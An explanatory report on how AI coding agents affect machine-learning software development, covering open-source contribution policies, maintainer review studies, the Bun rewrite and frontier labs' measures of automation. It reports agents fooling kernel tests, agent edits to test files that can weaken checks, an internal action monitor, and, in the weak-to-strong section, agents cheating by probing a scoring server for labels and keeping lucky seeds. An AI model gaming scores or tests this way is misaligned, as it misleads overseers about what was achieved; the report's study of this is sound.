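The team would even consider an exception to its ban on unread code in the main repository if people had reviewed such a verifier. Kernels look like good candidates because an engineer could read a short checking program instead of thousands of lines of CUDA. But agents have succeeded in fooling kernel tests, so the checking program would have to be written very carefully.

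Yang also wants to give the owner of each part of PyTorch more say. Under his proposal, a change to that part could not be merged until the owner endorsed it or a set period passed. The owner is supposed to understand how the whole part works, and learning that takes anyone longer than an agent takes to write a patch.

### Why Transformers and JAX turn some agents away

The first problem for projects that accept work from strangers is the volume of submissions. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) estimates that Transformers received about 44 AI-written pull requests a month in the third quarter of 2025 and 167 in April 2026. Most were incomplete or wrong. Many were duplicates, because a newly reported bug could attract ten or twenty attempts at the same fix within hours. In one case, 39 people each sent a pull request making the same small change to a different model,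 when a single pull request could have covered them all.

Even the wrong fixes can be informative. Twenty-eight independent pull requests about problems with tokenizers, the code that divides text into tokens, probably mean that this part of the library needs work. Hugging Face's researchers therefore tried treating the submissions as bug reports. They grouped the duplicates and had agents merge hundreds of the pull requests into a separate copy of the library.

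Three small models then got the same scores on three tests with the copy as with the original. This is weak evidence that the changes were safe. Two of the nine original scores were zero and could not have fallen, and every score was a multiple of 0.05, which suggests that each test used very few questions. Hugging Face also notes that the changes may have affected code that these tests never run.

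Hugging Face now asks first-time contributors to its Transformers library not to use agents for pull requests or bug reports, and asks everyone not to let autonomous agents submit anything. Maintainers will probably close pull requests without review if they look agent-written. More experienced contributors may use AI if they disclose it, read every changed line and run the relevant tests. Hugging Face reasons that a person who only passes on an agent's output adds nothing, since the maintainers could have run the agent themselves.

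JAX bans agents that write and submit code on their own. Contributors may use AI, but they must be able to explain the code and how it fits into the project. They may not use AI to write for them in discussions, except to translate or correct grammar. A human reviewer has to read and approve everything. LLVM, a compiler project that many AI tools build on, asks contributors to label work that contains a lot of AI-generated material.

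These policies exist because people can now produce a plausible pull request in seconds, but a maintainer still needs as long as before to find out whether it is any good. The policies are not evidence that agents write worse code than people. Hugging Face's own staff use agents, and a maintainer who knows the project can quickly spot a bad suggestion from one.

### Half of the passing patches would be rejected

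For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and two general programming tools, Sphinx and pytest. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch. It also mixed in 47 of the engineers' original patches, all merged months or years earlier. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

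After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The models' SWE-bench scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers approved only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due only to code quality.

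The human standard of 68% is less precise than METR's error bars suggest, because METR treats it as exact. It is based on only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%. The maintainers also could not run the projects' tests, and some may have recognised the old patches. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to add, and this favoured the agents.

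METR doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas engineers usually revise a patch after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. Newer models would probably do better. But the original patches were small, averaging about 17 changed lines, compared with 1,818 in InfraDev. Large changes leave more room for bad design decisions, so the gap between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer could be wider for work on training and serving systems.

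### What happened to agents' pull requests on GitHub

Several larger studies follow real pull requests instead of asking maintainers for hypothetical decisions. They rely mainly on AIDev, a collection of pull requests that AI agents submitted to open-source projects on GitHub. The projects cover software of all kinds, not machine-learning frameworks in particular, and nearly all of the pull requests in these studies date from 2025. AIDev also excludes projects that prohibit AI-written pull requests.

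*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that 489 Python projects had merged 77% of agent pull requests (7,293 of 9,428). The rate was 90% for OpenAI's Codex, 76% for Claude Code and 38% for Cognition's Devin. Codex accounts for most of the sample, and without it the overall rate falls to 55%. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding by AIDev's creators that projects merge agents' pull requests significantly less often than people's.

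Merge rates are a poor measure of code quality. A maintainer may reject good code because somebody else has already fixed the bug. In one study of rejected agent pull requests, the agent had clearly failed in only 35.7% of cases. A project may also merge code that nobody has examined. Yoshioka and colleagues found that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the same account that submitted them, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. This doesn't always mean that an agent approved its own work, because the account may belong to the person using the agent.

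*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites earlier work that found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agent pull requests. The share that nobody reviewed is probably lower, because someone may have read the code without leaving a comment.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) compared agents with people who also lacked permission to change the project directly. The agents' pull requests had 63.7% lower odds of getting a human review. For example, if people's pull requests got a review 73% of the time, the agents' would get one about 50% of the time.

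Soualhi and Suleiman worry most about pull requests that change both a program and the files that control how the project tests and deploys it. These made up about 4.5% of agents' pull requests, but roughly half of them were merged without outside review, typically within about half an hour. An agent that can edit the testing files can, even by accident, weaken the checks on its own code.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied how merged code fared by looking for later pull requests that repaired it. They started with fixes to the same files within 30 days, then used a language model to judge whether each one corrected the earlier change. When they checked a sample by hand, 90% of the fixes the model had identified were genuine.

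Over the same months, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). In 69.6% of the agent cases, the agent that made the original change also wrote the fix.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a different method and got a more favourable result. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people and found that the agents' pull requests were no more likely to introduce bugs, and sometimes less likely. The two studies used different projects and definitions, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the difference in bugs is small, at least for the fairly simple changes that agents mostly made in 2025.

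Thirty days is long enough for obvious bugs to appear but too short for a design to become a burden. None of these studies measures how much harder the code is to change a year later, the problem that maintainers of large projects worry about most.

### Could AI do the reviewing?

If agents can write code faster than people can read it, other agents could review it. An AI reviewer can check every line of every pull request without tiring, and a project can run as many reviewers as it can pay for. If this worked well enough, it would remove the bottleneck that Yang and Hugging Face describe.

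Some automated maintenance already works. Meta's RADAR system estimates how risky each code change is and approves the safe ones without a human reviewer. Yang says its approvals are good, and PyTorch plans to build its own version, though only for maintainers who are already allowed to approve changes to the affected files. The project also plans an AI checker for specific mistakes that people forget to look for, such as accidentally adding a public function. Yang's *mergedog* (2026) describes a tool that takes over after a person has approved a pull request. It starts the tests, checks whether any failures are real and fixes simple ones, but a person still gives the command to merge.

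The companies that sell AI reviewers make bigger claims. Qodo reports that 80% of pull requests get no human comments when its customers turn on AI review. This could mean that the AI found everything worth mentioning, or that people stopped reviewing the code.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Ferdous and their colleagues (2026) tried to test these claims on AIDev data. Projects merged 45.2% of the agent pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. They then examined 98 pull requests that projects had closed without merging after purely automated review. In 60% of these, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem.

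This is weaker evidence against AI review than it appears. Chowdhury and Ferdous caution that their results show only a correlation. People may have ignored some pull requests because nobody wanted the changes, in which case better comments wouldn't have helped. The study also counted a comment as important if it contained certain keywords, which can miss useful advice. And 36 of the 98 closed pull requests had comments from GitHub's security scanner, which looks for vulnerabilities and isn't meant to judge a change as a whole.

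More recent experience suggests that AI reviewers still give minor problems too much weight. In October, Yang (2026) complained in *AI Agents* that Claude was "overly aggressive" as a reviewer and wrote down rules for when a problem should hold up a change. One rule is to fix existing faults in the code separately. Others concern problems that might never arise in practice or that matter too little to justify an elaborate solution. Unnecessary objections create work for the author and for whoever has to settle the argument.

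Instructions like Yang's may solve much of this, and better models may solve more. AI could plausibly take over most of the search for bugs within a few years. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same mistakes twice. A reviewer also has to decide whether the project wants a change at all, which depends on what its maintainers are willing to support for years. A company such as Anthropic can make that decision internally for its own code, while the maintainers of an open project have to satisfy users and contributors who want different things.

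### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

The most impressive case of AI checking AI comes from outside machine learning, in the rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner started Bun in 2021 in the language Zig, and in 2026 he used Claude to rewrite it in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite.

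The work went roughly as follows, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*:

1. Sumner divided the code into four parts and assigned 16 copies of Claude to each. He told them not to run slow commands, including Rust's build tool.
2. The 64 agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Two AI reviewers looked for faults in each commit before it went in.
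3. Nothing compiled at first, so Claude worked through about 1,600 compiler errors, which took around 12 hours.
4. Agents then repaired the program until it passed Bun's existing tests.

The rewrite took 11 days, and Sumner spent most of them supervising. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Sumner describes reading the agents' output for problems and changing the process that produced them, instead of correcting the code himself. He at first expected the experiment to fail, but decided to merge the result after most of the tests began to pass.

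This added a million lines in 11 days, more than anyone could read carefully. Sumner relied on the AI reviewers and, above all, on a test suite with a million assertions, or individual checks on what the program does. The tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the Rust version had to pass the same ones as the Zig version. By July, Willison had found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's Claude Code program, which suggests that Claude Code users were already running the new version.

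This is strong evidence that size alone doesn't put large codebases beyond agents. It also shows that AI review and good tests can replace line-by-line reading for some very large changes. But Sumner had unusual advantages. The old program specified what the new one should do in almost every case, and as Bun's creator he could merge it without persuading a community of independent maintainers.

When the PyTorch team adds a feature, it has to decide which users to serve, which old behaviour to preserve and which future chips to plan for, and it may not find out for years whether it decided well. Porting a program postpones most of these decisions because the program's behaviour stays the same. Bun's team will face them again as soon as it changes what the program does, and will then find out how easily people and agents can work with a million lines of code that no person wrote.

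## What the AI laboratories report about their own code

The laboratories that build frontier models have the best agents months before anyone else, and they can change their own code without persuading a community of outside maintainers. If agents are changing how people develop AI, the effect should appear in these companies first. But outsiders can't inspect their repositories. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The companies also sell the agents whose use they describe, which gives them a reason to pick flattering measures.

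### The share that AI writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only lines that reach production and that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Even for production code, 80% may be too low, because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include some that other programs generated.

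The AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to TechSpot. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the 75% as code that AI generated and engineers approved, Tom's Hardware reports. The engineers may have read the code carefully or only glanced at it, and the percentage doesn't show how much they specified beforehand or corrected afterwards. Naam calculated from Google's data that the company's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes, so much of the 75% may consist of small pieces that a person had already defined.

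### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

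The two figures are hard to reconcile. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude wrote 80% of the 800, that leaves 160 lines, more than the engineer merged in a day in 2024. People who spend their days directing agents are unlikely to type more code than they used to, so Claude or other programs probably wrote many of those 160 lines too.

Neither figure measures uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI than they would without it. Imagine three teams that each used to finish ten equally valuable features a month, at 1,000 lines per feature, and then adopted AI in different ways:

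| How the team uses AI | Lines merged per month | Volume of code | Share written by AI | Features finished | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes the code, and checking it takes almost as long as writing it did | 11,000 | 1.1× | 90% | 11 | 1.1× |
| Agents write long-winded code, and the team accepts it | 80,000 | 8× | 90% | 16 | 1.6× |
| People write the code, and AI finds bugs and explains old code to them | 20,000 | 2× | 0% | 20 | 2× |

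The team with no AI-written code gains the most. The other two have the same share of AI-written code, but one merges seven times as many lines as the other.

In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very low value. A reader objected that engineers at good companies are still responsible for what they merge, so worthless code shouldn't be merged unless standards had collapsed. The objection has some force when applied to Anthropic's figures, because they count only merged code.

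But code can deserve merging and still be worth much less than the labor a person would have needed to write it. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic presumably would never have paid someone to spend four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's best work.

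Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times the code would mean for uplift if each line were as good and as compact as before. All of his models put the uplift from coding agents alone above twofold, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A textbook formula shows how such an estimate works. Suppose research output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as having ideas and interpreting results:

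output = √(code × other work)

If the amount of code grows eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If agents need twice as many lines as people to do the same thing, useful code grows only fourfold and output doubles.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one reader considered the opposite case, in which every result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding used to take half of people's time, making it instantaneous could at most double the number of results and the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code doesn't fit that case unless most of the new code is waste. Engineers at Anthropic must therefore be using far more code per result than before, and it is still unclear how much they gain from the extra code.

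### How much faster the staff think they work

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded the low-value extra work that raises the line count. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

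The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a new figure from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

A literal twelvefold gain would mean doing a 40-hour week's work, including the meetings, the waiting for experiments and the thinking, in 3 hours and 20 minutes. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company.

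METR's main reason to distrust such answers is a randomised trial it ran in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time. The trial used agents from early 2025 on projects the developers knew intimately, so it is weak evidence of how fast anyone works with AI today, but it is still the best evidence of how badly people can misjudge their own speed. The developers were off by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80), and the same error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold estimate to 2.7. The error could be larger or smaller at a laboratory, but it would have to reach a factor of four to erase the whole gain.

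Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation of the problems it had when it tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These are probably the people who gain most from it, so their absence makes the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. In February, METR (2026) set out alternatives, such as shorter and more intense experiments, records of how developers use AI, and questionnaires. A laboratory that ran a trial on its own staff would face the same refusals, and probably more of them.

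METR (2026) estimated how much time AI saved seven of its technical staff, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts they had produced in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the true gain is substantially lower.

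One reason is that the transcripts cover only the tasks people gave to Claude. If those tasks used to take a third of a person's time and now go 13 times as fast, the person's work overall goes only 1.4 times as fast. Some of the people at Anthropic who answered "12" may have been thinking of the tasks they hand over instead of their whole job.

Workers also report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In METR's survey of technical workers, published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in value at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Asked about value at different dates in the same words, respondents gave 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. If laboratory staff answer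 as the survey's respondents did, they will report a larger increase in speed than in value.

### Whether the code works, and who reads it

Anthropic has Claude judge whether real Claude Code sessions succeeded. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

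In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time on the running jobs, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

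A 50-point change in six months is too large to come from the judge's biases alone, but the 76% is harder to interpret. Engineers choose which problems to give Claude, and Anthropic notes that changes in the workload can move the rate from month to month. A session also ends before anyone knows how well the code will hold up. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches they reviewed that had passed their tests, and a judge that reads only the session could miss the same faults those tests missed.

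Anthropic relies on its staff's opinions to judge code quality, meaning how well another engineer can understand the code and build on it. Many of them think that Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and is "roughly at parity today", though they don't all agree. The company expects Claude's code to be better than people's within the year. A blind comparison like METR's, which Anthropic has the means to run, would be much better evidence.

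Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because there is so much more code to read. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need eight hours to read eight times as much with the same care. Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Anthropic tested Claude's reviews on old changes and found that they would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Good engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is useful, but Claude would still have missed most of them. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude raises false alarms.

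*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, reports a similar pattern at one company, where merged pull requests per engineer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. According to the abstract, as quoted in MentorCruise's *How to Tell Whether AI Tooling Actually Made Your Team Faster*, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled and automated review overtook human review, while merge and revert rates stayed steady.

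The steady revert rate is reassuring, since careless merging should have raised it, but twice as many changes at the same rate still means twice as many reverts. MentorCruise points out that the company had been aiming for more merged pull requests per engineer, and engineers who know their pull requests are being counted can split their work into smaller ones. The study makes Anthropic's account of its review bottleneck more believable. It can't show how much a frontier laboratory gains, because it counts changes at one company and doesn't measure their value.

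Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but their software releases by only 30%. Most of the extra activity had therefore not turned into extra products, at least not yet.

The loss could be smaller at a laboratory, where a researcher can use a script for an experiment within minutes and never release it. It could also be larger, because faster programming doesn't help a researcher who is waiting for a free GPU. These results from other companies are a good reason not to read Anthropic's eightfold increase as eight times as much research, but they don't show how much more research it represents.

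### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure that doesn't depend on lines of code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it together with figures on oversight and computing power. The company calls it the R&D Automation Index, and it rates each kind of work on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale has six levels, and Anthropic's results depend mainly on the top three:

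| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI plays no part |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level request, and a person supervises |
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, builds and tests a solution and puts it into use with no person involved |

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the index:

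1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 are at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff do each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude grader assigned the level.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and that none of it was fully autonomous. So people still closely directed roughly two thirds of the work.

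The increase from under 1% to 26% makes the change look more sudden than it was, because the index counts a kind of task in full once it reaches AL4 and not at all before then. If many kinds of task were just below AL4 in February, a moderate improvement in the models could have moved a quarter of the work across the threshold. The index could also stay flat for months while the models improve at tasks that are far from the next level.

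Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges AI companies have no standard method for measuring how much of this work AI leads, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. If the AI grader consistently gives Claude too much credit, the 26% figure is too high, but the upward trend is probably real. Records also tend to describe the finished work better than the conversations that led to it, so a grader might miss some of what people contributed.

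"Supervises" can also mean different things. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action the agents take before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. The engineers who start the agents also watch them, but machines now do much of the routine supervision.

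The November assessment let METR, an outsider, compare the index with other internal evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the assessment, lists what METR could see, including surveys by team, counts of lines and pull requests, documents on autonomous research and about 15 interviews. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by contributing on its own. Their account agrees with the index, which puts most of the work at AL3. METR also saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

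Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it’s hard to say exactly how much." ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full.

Five days after the assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI doubling the pace at which models improve. The company said it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (filing quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

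### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

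The intern needs a lot of help. In the six months before the announcement, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

We can't tell from these numbers whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the better agents. OpenAI's result sounds much worse than Anthropic's 76% success rate, but Anthropic counts a session as successful only if the agent needed no corrections, whereas OpenAI includes successes that people helped with. Anthropic also groups tasks by how open-ended they are, and OpenAI groups them by how long they would take a person, so a task in Anthropic's hardest group might take an engineer an hour or a week.

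OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. With an eight-hour workday, the August figure is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The hours include failed attempts, and an agent may achieve much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

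The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those in the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, those amounts exceed $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but a company that spends this much must believe the agents save its researchers a lot of time, or soon will.

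Some of OpenAI's evidence comes from how its researchers behave. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but fewer people came in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Requests for technical help have also declined in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken them over. This evidence is more convincing than another poll because researchers have no obvious reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless they get good enough answers elsewhere. It shows that agents are useful for fixing broken experiments, a common source of delay.

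OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that it also had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by task using Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which has more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they produced more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the total. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision about what to try next can take a single sentence while the code to try it takes thousands of lines. The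 small share of planning therefore doesn't show how often researchers ask an agent what to do next, or how often they take its advice.

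## Agents that choose their own experiments

An agent can be very good at running a researcher's experiments but bad at choosing them. In tests so far, agents often do better than people when they are given a score to improve, but they do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what to try, which results to trust and when to abandon an idea.

### Suggesting the next step

Anthropic has tested whether its models would have given its researchers good advice. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It then looked for moments when the researcher went in a wrong direction before the session got back on track. Several Claude models read the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged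 whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of 129 such moments. In April 2026, Mythos Preview beat the researcher in 64% of them.

Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so these figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. If we took two equally good chess players, collected only the first player's mistakes and asked the second for alternatives, the second would look stronger.

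To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic also tested the opposite case, using 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

How the models compare with researchers overall depends on how common detours are. Suppose every decision belongs to one of these two groups and the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. If one decision in five is a detour, the model's suggestion would be better than the researchers' choice 29% of the time. About two thirds of decisions would have to be detours for that figure to reach 50%, which seems unlikely at a leading laboratory.

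The increase from 51% to 64% is more useful than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments, but the difference is only about 17 moments. The judge also knew that the researcher's choice had gone badly. Nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have gone just as badly.

### A research problem with a score

Running a project is much harder than choosing one step. Anthropic had agents try it in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. People may one day face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The agents had to propose methods, test them and share what they learned.

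The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the strong student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same student would have scored 80% with correct labels, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap between 60% and 80%. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

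Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for seven days would have worked 112. The researchers also only tuned existing methods, so we don't know what they could have invented in the same number of hours.

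Some of the agents' ideas succeeded even though the researchers had expected them to fail. One method trained the student on only half of the examples and recovered 0.75 of the gap. It kept the examples whose labels fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data, for instance because similar examples had the same label.

People still helped the agents choose what to try by giving each one a different, deliberately vague research direction. When Wen and colleagues left these directions out, the nine agents soon settled on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. The agents did best with varied starting points and the freedom to change their plans as results came in.

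The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so some worked out the correct labels for the five examples they were least sure about by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. The 0.97 therefore comes from a test that the agents could practise on. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that they hadn't used to develop it, but another method worked on the mathematics and failed on the code.

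Wen and colleagues then tried one of the better methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, since it relies on the model's own preferences and they had asked for these only as a single letter, A or B. But they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to find them.

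They think the hard part of such research will now be designing measures that agents can improve without overfitting. Models failed a similar task in METR's November tests.

### Training models against the official versions

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. The agent has ten hours on a single H100 GPU to raise the model's score on one test, and it has to find its own data and choose a training method. It may search the web, but it may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The benchmark covers all 28 combinations of four base models and seven tests.

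In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score, 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, and their developers' official post-trained versions scored 51.1%. By April, according to Clark, the best agents had reached 25% to 28%. Part of the improvement over the base models required little skill, because those models scored 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for newer agents in November, but the figures here cover only one of the base models, Qwen3-4B:

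| Test | Subject | Official model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | calling software functions | 84.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 82.2 | 75.0 | 51.5 |
| HumanEval | programming | 70.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 |
| ArenaHard | creative writing | 49.2 | 13.6 | 37.2 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 33.3 | 30.5 | 27.7 |
| HealthBench | health advice | 29.6 | 27.5 | 32.6 |
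| AIME | competition mathematics | 26.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| Weighted average | | 44.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 |

The untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap to the official version. In March, Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap across all four base models. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Qwen3-4B may be easier to improve than the others, but a difference this large probably reflects better agents.

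The official developers used thousands of GPU-hours, compared with the agents' ten. But the developers had to make one model that was good at everything, whereas an agent could train a separate model for each test. Sol's 93.5 on function calling and its 13.6 on creative writing come from two such models. Specialising explains how agents can beat the official version on a single test, as they already could in March. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, where Google's own version scored 67%.

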